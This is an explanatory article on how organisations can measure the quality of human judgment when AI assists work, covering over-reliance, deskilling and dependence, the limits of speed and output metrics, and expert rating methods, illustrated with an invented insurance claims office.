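# Measuring the quality of human judgment in AI-assisted work

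## What is good judgment at work, and what would count as growth or dependence?

In many jobs, an AI system now does part of the work before a person decides. A doctor reads a scan that software has already marked up, or an auditor starts from a computer's list of suspicious entries. Measuring the quality of human judgment here means finding out how well people decide with the AI's help, whether that help improves their decisions, and how well they would decide if the AI were no longer available. Employers mostly count things such as hours saved and documents produced. In an October 2026 magazine column, *Output Is Easy to Count, But Capability Isn’t*, Unnithan argues that such figures measure what people can do with AI but not what they can still do without it.

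Judgment here means choosing or assessing where no rule settles the answer, including deciding whether to accept what an AI proposes. It takes judgment to decide whether a customer will ever pay their invoices, but not to add them up. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, tells auditors in its *Professional Judgement Guidance* (2022) that there is "no precise formula" for exercising judgment well. In an article published by the bank UBS, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman likens judgment to measurement under uncertainty, and adds that once a rule or an algorithm makes the decision, it is no longer a judgment problem. Someone who accepts every AI recommendation has therefore in effect adopted a rule and is no longer judging the cases, even if their name is on every decision.

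Some economists use the word "judgment" more narrowly. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) splits a decision into prediction and judgment. When a bank must approve or refuse a card payment, prediction supplies the probability of fraud. Judgment is the work of finding out what each result is worth, such as how bad it is to approve a fraud or refuse an honest customer. The bank picks the action *x* with the highest expected value of *u*(*x*, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world. It uses prediction to sharpen the probabilities of θ and judgment to find *u*, the value of each result.

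If a missed fraud costs a bank nine times as much as a wrongly refused payment, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. If a missed fraud costs only three times as much, the threshold is 25%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 15% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same.

The 2019 model assumed that only people could do this part. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), by the same economists, describes generative AI as providing aspects of judgment too. Defining judgment as whatever machines can't do would therefore be a mistake. The broad definition is also more practical for measurement, since doctors and auditors spend much of their day on questions of fact that no rule settles.

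### Where judgment enters

In a hypothetical insurance claims office, an AI recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a human reviewer decides. The reviewer can exercise judgment when framing the task, assessing the AI's output, and making the final decision. All figures for this office below are also invented.

Framing means deciding what question to answer and which answers are possible. A reviewer who asks only whether a storm damaged the roof may never ask whether the roof was already failing. The Financial Reporting Council treats framing as a separate step and warns that a bad frame can spoil a judgment even if every later step goes well. In one of its examples, an audit partner asks whether a property's value is wrong by enough to matter to the accounts of a whole group of companies. A second reviewer points out that a smaller error could still change the reported profit of one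 segment that investors watch closely, which the partner would have missed even with a correct answer to the original question.

There is a theoretical reason to think that AI makes this part of the job more important. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish "opportunity judgment", the ability to spot what is worth working on, from "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action to take. In the simplest version of their model, a worker finds the next improvement with probability γ, gains a net benefit *M* from each one, and stops when she fails to find another. The expected value of this process is γ*M*/(1 − γ), which is *M* for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4*M* for one with γ = 0.8. A tool that raises *M* by a given amount is therefore worth four times as much to the second worker. This result comes from a model, not from workplace data, but it suggests that a measurement scheme that ignores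 framing could miss the skill that is becoming more valuable.

Assessing the AI's output is a different activity. The reviewer has to work out whether this recommendation is sound for this claim, what to check, and what the AI couldn't have known.

The final decision is the easiest of the three to record, which may be why people treat it as proof that humans remain in charge. *Atria Dawn* (2026) uses participants' own reports to describe who proposed and who selected the options in AI-assisted tasks. Humans made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope and in 85.5% of decisions about methods or parameters. The most common pattern for methods was for the AI to propose and the human to select (55.4%). Even among 151 tasks that participants said they couldn't have done without AI, humans selected the final goal in 144.

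These are participants' own accounts, and they show who chose but not how well. "AI proposes, human selects" covers both a reviewer who weighs four options against the file and one who clicks on the top suggestion. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people auditing generative AI with the help of AI agents, makes the same criticism of designs that merely leave the final decision to a human. If the output already contains the reasoning, the person asked to approve it may not do much reasoning of their own, so it matters who did the reasoning as well as who gave the approval.

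### Good decisions and good results

*Defining Decision Quality*, an educational page on decision-making, gives the example of someone who applies for a job that suits them, after thinking sensibly about the odds and the effort, and doesn't get it. Applying was still a good decision. Most people accept this at once, but find it harder to apply the same reasoning to a colleague whose project has just failed.

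Decision quality is how good a decision was given what the person could have known when making it. The outcome also depends on luck. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes that poker players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging a play by whether it won the hand. Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias. The guide's criteria are whether a decision fitted the facts and the values of the people it served, was practical, and left room to change course. Outcomes still carry information because better decisions lead to better results on average, but it takes many decisions for that average to show.

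Another limitation of outcomes, as the ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) points out, is that managers see the results of the option they chose but never those of the option they rejected. They don't see the counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise. In AI-assisted work, the counterfactual of most interest is the decision the same person would have made without the AI. If a reviewer and an AI together refuse a fraudulent claim, the AI improved the outcome only if the reviewer would otherwise have paid the claim.

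### Taking advice from a machine

Much of the judgment in AI-assisted work consists of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured this kind of judgment. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference.

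Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion with too little checking, is one cause of over-reliance. The Financial Reporting Council gives the example of a trainee auditor whose software marks some accounting entries as high-risk because staff posted them at a weekend. She knows from earlier work that this finance team often works weekends, but she doesn't use that knowledge and plans extra checks on all the entries because a specialised program flagged them as unusual. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output.

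Raees and Papangelis point out that how often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of good judgment, growth or dependence. If the AI is usually right, a person who simply complies will usually be right too.

### Scores that need to stay apart

In the invented claims office, reviewers working alone are right in 70% of cases. The AI alone is right in 80%. Reviewers and AI together are right in 81%. (The example grants the office something that real ones seldom have, an agreed right answer for every case.)

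The 81% is assisted performance, or how well people do with the AI available. It is 11 percentage points higher than reviewers score alone, a gain researchers call augmentation, but only one point higher than the AI scores alone. Complementarity is when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), calls this "synergy".

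Real teams usually fall short of it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 comparisons where the experimenters also tested the AI alone, the pair performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The exact figures deserve some caution because results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits. The earlier meta-analysis found the same pattern in a mostly different set of studies.

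A new hire who knows nothing about claims and accepts every recommendation will be right in 80% of cases, one percentage point below the experienced reviewers. The office could hardly tell them apart by their assisted performance alone.

That requires measuring unaided skill, which is how well a person does without the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes the common experimental design, which tests people before they get the AI, while they use it, and after it is removed. The claims office does this over six months. It also tests similar reviewers who worked without AI during those months, and they now score 72%, up two points. They may have learned from six more months of claims, or the second batch of cases may have been a little easier. Either way, two points of change would have happened without the AI, so the office has to subtract them from the AI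 users' change before crediting or blaming the AI. Here are two ways the test could come out for the AI users.

| | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group, no AI | 70% | 72% |
| AI users with the AI | 81% | 81% |
| AI users unaided, result A | 70% | 75% |
| AI users unaided, result B | 70% | 64% |

Growth is a rise in unaided skill compared with similar people who did not use the AI. In result A, the AI users gained 5 points and the comparison group gained 2, so growth was 3 points. If the groups had started from different levels, we would still subtract the comparison group's change from the AI users' change. In the experiment behind *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who got feedback to help them decide what to hand over to an AI assistant scored close to the no-AI group on an unaided test. That result is useful if the worry is lost learning, but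 matching the comparison group isn't growth. In the claims office, it would correspond to a score of 72%.

Deskilling is a fall in unaided skill compared with similar people who did not use the AI. In result B, the reviewers ended 8 points behind the comparison group because their own score fell by 6 points and they missed 2 points they would otherwise have gained. Assisted performance is 81% in both results, so a manager who looked only at that number would not notice the loss of skill.

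Dependence is good performance with the AI that is lost when the AI is removed, and it comes in degrees. On the first day the reviewers already stood to lose 11 points without the AI, which only means that the AI was useful. In result B they stand to lose 17. In result A they stand to lose 6, so they have grown but still depend on the AI a little. The loss can also increase for a harmless reason, when the AI improves and the reviewers stay as good as they were.

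A score of 64% doesn't show what caused it, either. The usual explanation is disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes how each act of delegation can be reasonable while together they erode the skill. But reviewers might also have absorbed the AI's mistakes and begun to repeat them unaided, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls mis-skilling, a term it credits to Berzin and Topol. A total score can't separate the two explanations, though looking at which cases people got wrong might. A third possibility is more favourable to the AI users. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* suggests that doctors' core competence may shift towards checking and correcting what the AI produces. If something similar happened in the claims office, a test of unaided claims decisions would miss the improvement, and the office would need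 to test checking separately.

Dependence doesn't require deskilling. The new hire who accepts everything performs at 80% with the AI and might do little better than a coin toss without it. This new hire depends heavily on the AI but hasn't lost the skill, because they never had it. Medical writers call this never-skilling, where the AI does the work through which the skill would have formed. The idea is plausible but still mostly a hypothesis. Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking. To tell never-skilling from deskilling, an office will need a test from before the AI arrived, because a new hire who never learned and a veteran whose skills have declined can get the same score without the AI.

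## Why do speed and output figures miss changes in judgment?

Testing unaided skill takes planning, whereas work software produces efficiency figures with almost no extra effort. Managers commonly use four of these figures, and they can fill in all four without knowing whether any decision was right. Time per task is how long someone works on a case before closing it, and volume is how many cases they close in a week. The share of work done with AI is the fraction of documents, decisions or lines of code in which the AI had a part. AI laboratories also publish this figure about themselves. Hours saved usually come from a survey asking staff how much longer the work would have taken without the AI.

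The share of work done with AI is a poor guide even to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) tracked about 160,000 programmers and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) in the US, but that programmers' output rose by only 3.6%.

### Twice the claims and more mistakes

In the invented claims office, a reviewer without AI decides 100 claims a week and gets 70% of them right, which leaves 30 errors. With the AI, she decides 200 and gets 81% right, which leaves 38. Her output doubles and her accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, yet she makes eight more wrong decisions a week.

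| One reviewer's week | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| With the AI, judging each claim | 200 | 162 | 38 |
| With the AI, accepting everything | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The number of errors is the volume multiplied by the error rate. The AI cut her error rate from 30% to 19%, so her errors increase once her volume exceeds 30/19, or about 1.58, times its earlier level. She could decide 157 claims a week without making more errors than before. To decide 200 with 30 errors, she would need to be right 85% of the time.

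Whether the eight extra errors matter depends on what would have happened to the other 100 claims without the AI, but the volume figure is 200 either way. If a colleague would have decided them unaided, the two reviewers would have made 60 errors between them, and the AI has reduced that to 38. If the office instead took on new customers because it could process claims faster, eight more people a week are getting a wrong decision.

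Efficiency figures also don't reveal that the new hire in the last row accepts every recommendation. The new hire handles as many claims as a reviewer who thinks about each one, and probably spends less time per task. Even a manager who counted errors would struggle to tell the two apart in a given week, because the number of errors in 200 decisions typically varies by five or six through chance alone.

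Most offices can't count errors quickly. A customer whose claim a reviewer wrongly refused may take months to appeal, and one whose claim she wrongly paid will probably never complain. The time she saved appears in this week's figures, but her mistakes appear much later in the appeals department's workload, if at all.

### Hard cases inside a good average

Suppose 80 of every 100 claims are routine and 20 are hard, and reviewers working alone get 70% of each kind right. With the AI, they get 90% of the routine claims right but only 45% of the hard ones. That makes 72 correct routine decisions and 9 correct hard ones, or 81% overall. Overall accuracy has risen by 11 percentage points, but accuracy has fallen by 25 points on the hard claims, which may be the reason the office employs experienced reviewers.

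AI can help with one task and hurt performance on another that looks similar. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) shows this in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (a leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

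About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants using it completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders scored their answers 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. The researchers built this case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interview notes changed the answer, and they checked beforehand that GPT-4 would struggle with it. Without AI, 84% of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also received training.

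A manager who ranked the three groups by speed, or by how clear and persuasive their recommendations were, would have put them in the reverse order of how often they were right. The consultants with GPT-4 took 18% less time than those without it, and the trained group took 30% less. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness, and gave the trained group the highest scores and the group without AI the lowest.

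This was a single task, chosen because the model would do badly on it, so it can't show how often such cases come up at work. The study also used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well solve the case. Later studies with stronger models still find that AI helps much more with some work than with other work that looks similar, although the largest studies measure output, not whether people reached the right answer.

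### Where the checking goes

One of these later studies, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed a software company as its output doubled. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The study analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which much stronger models than GPT-4 came out.

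The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use probably doesn't explain all of that increase. Developers chose when to start using AI, and when the researchers compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months, their more cautious estimate was a 1.46-fold rise. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect.

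The company ended up with 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%. At the start, 11 of every 100 pull requests got no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them got no human review, a ninefold increase.

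Much of the judgment about whether code is good enough happens in review, so this was a large change in how much judgment people exercised, and the count of merged pull requests didn't show it. But review comments are an incomplete measure too, because maintainers may inspect code without leaving a trace. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) gives this caution about its finding that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. At the company, pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, so reviewers don't seem to have checked AI code less closely. Human review can also involve AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which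 changes deserved their attention.

The company's code also didn't visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be easy to maintain.

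The company's target also illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The meaning of a merged pull request changed, because colleagues had reviewed about nine in ten of them in early 2025 but about two in three by April 2026. He et al. looked for the cheating that people usually associate with the law, such as splitting one piece of work into three, and found little sign of it. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in output.

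Output figures can differ depending on which stage of the work they measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Adopting successive generations of AI tools, up to agents that work on their own, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

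Their explanation is that people still have to do the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, and that more code is a poor substitute for human effort there. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which the study estimates at 0.25. A simplified version with equal weights shows what that implies. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1:

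*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If *X* rises to 2.8, as commits did, and *H* stays at 1, output *Y* rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, *Y* could not exceed 1.26.

As a measure of judgment, though, a release count has the same limitation as a commit count. Releases may lag because careful people refuse to ship poor code, or because an overloaded team has a backlog. Demirer and colleagues could infer software quality only indirectly, from data such as ratings and downloads, so they couldn't tell these two causes apart.

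Outside software, the checking often falls on whoever receives the work. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford use "workslop" for AI-made content that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The sender hasn't judged whether the document is any good, so the recipient has to. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, connect this to an old problem with shared office technology, which can help one person by making work for another who doesn't benefit.

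BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports a survey of 1,150 US desk workers. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Recipients said each instance took nearly two hours to deal with. From this, the researchers estimated a cost of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

The $9 million figure probably overstates what AI adds. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* reports that recipients spent about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. That is about a sixth of the total time, which would cut the figure to roughly $1.5 million. Recipients estimated all of these times themselves. Employees were also writing poor memos well before AI, as Axios (2025) points out in *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*.

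### Hours that people feel they have saved

People can be wrong about their own speed as well. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so an employer relying on a survey would have recorded a large time saving when the work had slowed down.

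The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR suspects the true gain was larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept some people away too.

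METR considered the finding that people estimate their own speed-up poorly much more robust than the slowdown, and the later update still treats such estimates as unreliable. If people can misjudge time, which is relatively easy to check against a clock, their reports that AI helps them make better decisions deserve at least as much caution.

### What efficiency figures are good for

Efficiency figures still have the advantage of being easy to collect and hard to dispute. Two managers who disagree about whether a refusal was wise can usually agree on how many claims the office closed that day. But time per task is becoming less clear. Some developers in METR's second experiment had trouble reporting how long a task took because they did other work while an AI agent worked on it.

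In several studies, quality also rose or held steady as people got faster. The consultants' work on the shoe project was quicker and better, and the improvement was even larger when Dell'Acqua and colleagues had shoe-design specialists grade it again. At the software company, output grew without an increase in the share of changes that developers had to undo. Where an AI is reliable on nearly every case, an employer may be right to care mostly about speed. But the researchers knew that quality hadn't fallen only because they had measured it separately.

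Efficiency figures can also make an AI look less useful than it is. In a trial with patent lawyers, the AI saved little time but the quality of the work rose, so a firm that looked only at hours might have dropped a tool that was helping.

Speed is more informative at the extremes. If a reviewer closes a forty-page claim file after ten seconds, she hasn't read it, and her manager can tell that without knowing the right answer. A long time on the file is much weaker evidence of judgment, since she may have been answering her email.

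## What can expert reviewers see in the work and the reasoning behind it?

Somebody who understands claims has to read the file to find out whether a reviewer judged a claim well, but one expert's opinion is an unreliable measure. In 1968, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, reports that a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 would mean that grades differed only because the essays did. The average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96.

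Few organisations can assign 17 experts to one file, so they try to make a few experts more consistent by giving them a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The trial with patent lawyers also used one. Nagl reports that when Strecker and colleagues tested this on a German mock law exam, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a points scheme and 2.94 with one. In the claims office, the criteria might cover whether the reviewer asked the right question, checked the facts that mattered, and dealt with evidence against her decision. Nagl recommends giving points for the argument and not for the result, because two people can reach opposite but defensible conclusions.

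### Scoring the work blind

The office starts by drawing files at random, because reviewers who chose their own would submit their best work. A random draw of 50 claims would contain only about ten hard ones, so it makes sense to sample hard claims at a higher rate and correct for this when calculating the overall average.

Next, someone who won't do the scoring removes the signs of AI use, such as the tool's logs and its recommendation, and puts every file into the same format. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), which tested an AI on the citation exams US law journals set for applicants, describes how the researchers copied out the model's answers so that they had the same medium and layout as everyone else's. Wording can still reveal AI use. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, reports one evaluator's judgments separately because that person had helped build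 such tools and was more likely to recognise their style. The office can check the blinding by asking raters to guess which files involved AI and seeing whether they do better than chance.

Raters who can't see the AI's recommendation can't tell whether the reviewer was right to accept it. They can instead score the decision blind and submit those scores, then see the recommendation and score how the reviewer handled it.

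Two raters score each file separately, because graders who have seen an earlier mark tend to give a similar one. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.58, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.58), or about 0.73, assuming the raters' errors are independent.

The choice of criteria matters as much as the procedure. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for graders who compared an AI's answers in an Indian legal exam with those of a top human candidate. The criteria cover legal accuracy, whether the cited cases exist, depth of analysis, structure, and language. Good structure and language are reasonable to expect from a lawyer, but AI can supply them with almost no human effort, so an office that wants to measure judgment should score them separately or leave them out.

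### How far two raters agree

Suppose two raters each mark 100 claim files as sound or unsound.

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: unsound | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 files, which seems good. But each of them calls 80% of files sound, so they would often agree even if they handed out their marks at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

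κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of files on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In this case *p*ₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since rater B agreed on only half of the 20 files that rater A called unsound.

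Kappa also depends on the mix of sound and unsound files. If each rater had called half the files unsound and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.6. For scores with several levels, weighted kappa counts small differences as partial agreement.

Agreement between experts is often modest. Nagl cites a weighted kappa of 0.49 among three experts who graded answers to Swiss law exams, and a kappa of 0.64 between attorneys who checked legal research against yes-or-no criteria. Low agreement may mean that the rubric is vague or that the raters hold different standards, and the office has to talk to the raters to find out which.

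Reviewers can also compare answers directly instead of scoring them against a rubric. In JudgmentBench, a test of ways to grade legal work, practising attorneys judged answers that an AI had written at three levels of quality. When they picked the better of two answers, their choices correlated with the intended order at 0.91, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. Those quality levels were artificial, and a ranking doesn't show a reviewer what she missed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detailed rubric is the better instrument.

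### When everyone makes the same mistake

The staff who make the decisions disagree too. *Noise*, a magazine article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. Kahneman's later book of the same title, written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same case.

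A noise audit measures this variation directly. The organisation gives identical cases to people who are supposed to be interchangeable and who each decide alone. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* recommends calling the exercise a "decision making study", keeping answers anonymous, and having everyone do it at the same time. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that at one insurance company, the median difference between two claims adjusters' payouts on the same claim was 43%. Payouts of $8,000 and $12,400, for example, differ by about 43% of their average. The median difference was 55% for underwriters, who set policy prices. Executives in various industries had expected about 10%. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman calls the cases "very routine".

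Some adjusters are stricter than others on every kind of claim. According to a review at Econlib, the book attributes more of the noise in many systems to pattern noise, which is variation in the kinds of cases each person judges strictly. One adjuster might be strict about storms and lenient about theft, while a colleague does the opposite. The two could have the same average payout and still disagree about almost every claim.

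A noise audit works without anyone knowing the right answers, which makes it practical but also means that it can't detect an error everyone shares. Suppose several reviewers estimate the same quantity. Bias *b* is their average error, and noise is the standard deviation of their errors. Each reviewer's error is then *b* + *d*, where *d* is her own deviation from the average. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Averaged over all reviewers, the middle term vanishes because the deviations sum to zero, which leaves:

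mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the claims office asks its reviewers to estimate the cost of repairing a storm-damaged building. Working alone, they are $2,000 too high on average, with noise of $8,000. The office then gives them all the same AI draft to start from, which overestimates the damage. Their bias rises to $7,000 and their noise falls to $3,000.

| | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error, one reviewer | Mean squared error, average of four reviewers |
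|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2 | 8 | 4 + 64 = 68 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Starting from the same AI draft | 7 | 3 | 49 + 9 = 58 | 49 + 2.25 = 51.25 |

A noise audit would show a great improvement, and a single reviewer's estimate is better on this measure. But the error the reviewers share has more than tripled, and second opinions no longer help much. If the reviewers' individual deviations are independent, averaging four estimates divides noise² by four but does not reduce bias². The average of four estimates made alone is therefore much more accurate than the average of four that start from the draft. The shared error also adds up across claims. If the same bias held over 1,000 similar claims, the office would overestimate the total by $7 million instead of $2 million.

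Raters who have all been reading AI drafts for a year may also pick up the same blind spots, and their kappa may rise as a result.

### Who did the thinking?

Even a panel of unbiased raters would have trouble judging a document that an AI helped to write. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested how experts rate AI answers to questions that call for judgment. Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten that someone else had written, and two Google AI systems answered all 40 at a similar length. The professors then read pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and chose the one in each pair that they would rather give to a student.

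Professors made 2,918 comparisons and preferred the AI answer in about 75% of those between an AI answer and a colleague's. Even the most successful professor's answers won only 51% of comparisons with the AI systems' answers. Professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The AI did nearly as well on hypothetical cases, where several answers may be defensible, as on questions about what a court had decided.

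The professors in the contest were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research, so the result doesn't show what they could have produced with more time and research. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part. Style may also have helped the AI, although length, clarity and similar features of the text explained only part of the preference for its answers.

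Salinas and colleagues didn't study people working with AI, but their result is a problem for anyone who does. A lawyer who pasted in the AI's answer would probably have scored better with these judges than one who thought the question through and spent three minutes writing her own. Markers of physics essays had a similar difficulty in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving human essays an average of 66.2 and AI essays 66.4.

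A person who leaves an AI draft unchanged may have considered it carefully and decided that it needed no changes, as Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The finished document would look the same if she hadn't thought about it.

### Getting at the reasoning

Suppose a reviewer refuses a storm claim because she thinks the roof was already failing. The simplest way to capture her reasoning is to have her write a decision record before anyone knows how the case turned out, giving her decision, her main reasons, how sure she is, and what would change her mind. If she writes it before seeing the AI's recommendation, it also shows what she thought on her own. Because the record is dated, she can't later persuade herself that she had doubts all along, as people usually do in hindsight. At three minutes each, records for 200 claims a week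 would take ten hours, so the office would have to record only a sample. The weakness is that people learn what a good record looks like, so after a few months the reasons may all sound alike. A reviewer can also have an AI write the reasons for her.

An interview about one decision gives more detail. The interviewer goes back through the file with the person who made the decision and asks what she noticed first, what else she considered, and when she made up her mind. This might take an hour of two people's time, plus the analysis. The main problem is that her memory may be wrong. If she has since heard that the claimant was a fraud, she may sincerely remember being suspicious even if she wasn't, so the interview should take place before the outcome is known and with the file open.

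Thinking aloud avoids some of this, because she says what she is thinking while she works. But it is slow, since a session covers only a few claims and someone has to transcribe and code the recording. She will probably also be more careful than usual when someone is observing her. And experienced people often recognise a familiar kind of case without being able to say how.

Edit histories are much easier to collect, since software can keep them for every case without interrupting anyone. Researchers have gone further and recorded programmers' screens. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures of how closely a finished text resembles what the AI supplied. But resemblance is ambiguous for the reason Lee and colleagues give. A person can also reword every sentence of a draft without considering whether it is right, and if staff learn that their manager counts edits, they'll make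 more of them.

When the office asks someone to defend a decision, it is hard to keep hindsight and rehearsal out of her answers. She has had time to prepare, perhaps with the AI's help, and if she speaks confidently she can make a good case for a decision she made for no particular reason. The most useful questions change the facts, such as whether she would still have refused if the roof had been two years old, or if the neighbours' roofs had all survived. She can usually say which facts would reverse her decision if she understood the case, but may struggle if she memorised the AI's explanation. This questioning takes perhaps fifteen minutes with a questioner who knows the file. It tests what she understands now, which may be more than she understood when she decided.

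### Asking people about their own thinking

A questionnaire costs less than any of these methods. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. For each of six kinds of mental activity, they reported less effort than they would have needed without AI in most examples, from 55% for evaluating work to 79% for understanding and organising information.

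Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that a person reported thinking critically about a task, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised those odds by about 30%.

The survey doesn't show that trusting AI makes people think less, and the researchers say their analysis can't establish causation. People may trust the AI most on easy tasks that need little thought anyway, and the survey didn't measure difficulty. Participants also had to compare their effort with what they imagined it would have been without the AI, and some confused less effort overall with less effort on critical thinking. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) develops a questionnaire specifically about critical thinking when using AI, which should make answers easier to compare, but it still relies on self-reports.

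Self-report works better for learning why people don't check AI output. A sales representative in Lee and colleagues' survey said he had little time to think about the AI's output because he had a daily quota and could lose his job if he missed it. Others assumed that someone else on the team would verify it. An edit history would not have shown these reasons, which a manager could act on.

### Can an AI do the reviewing?

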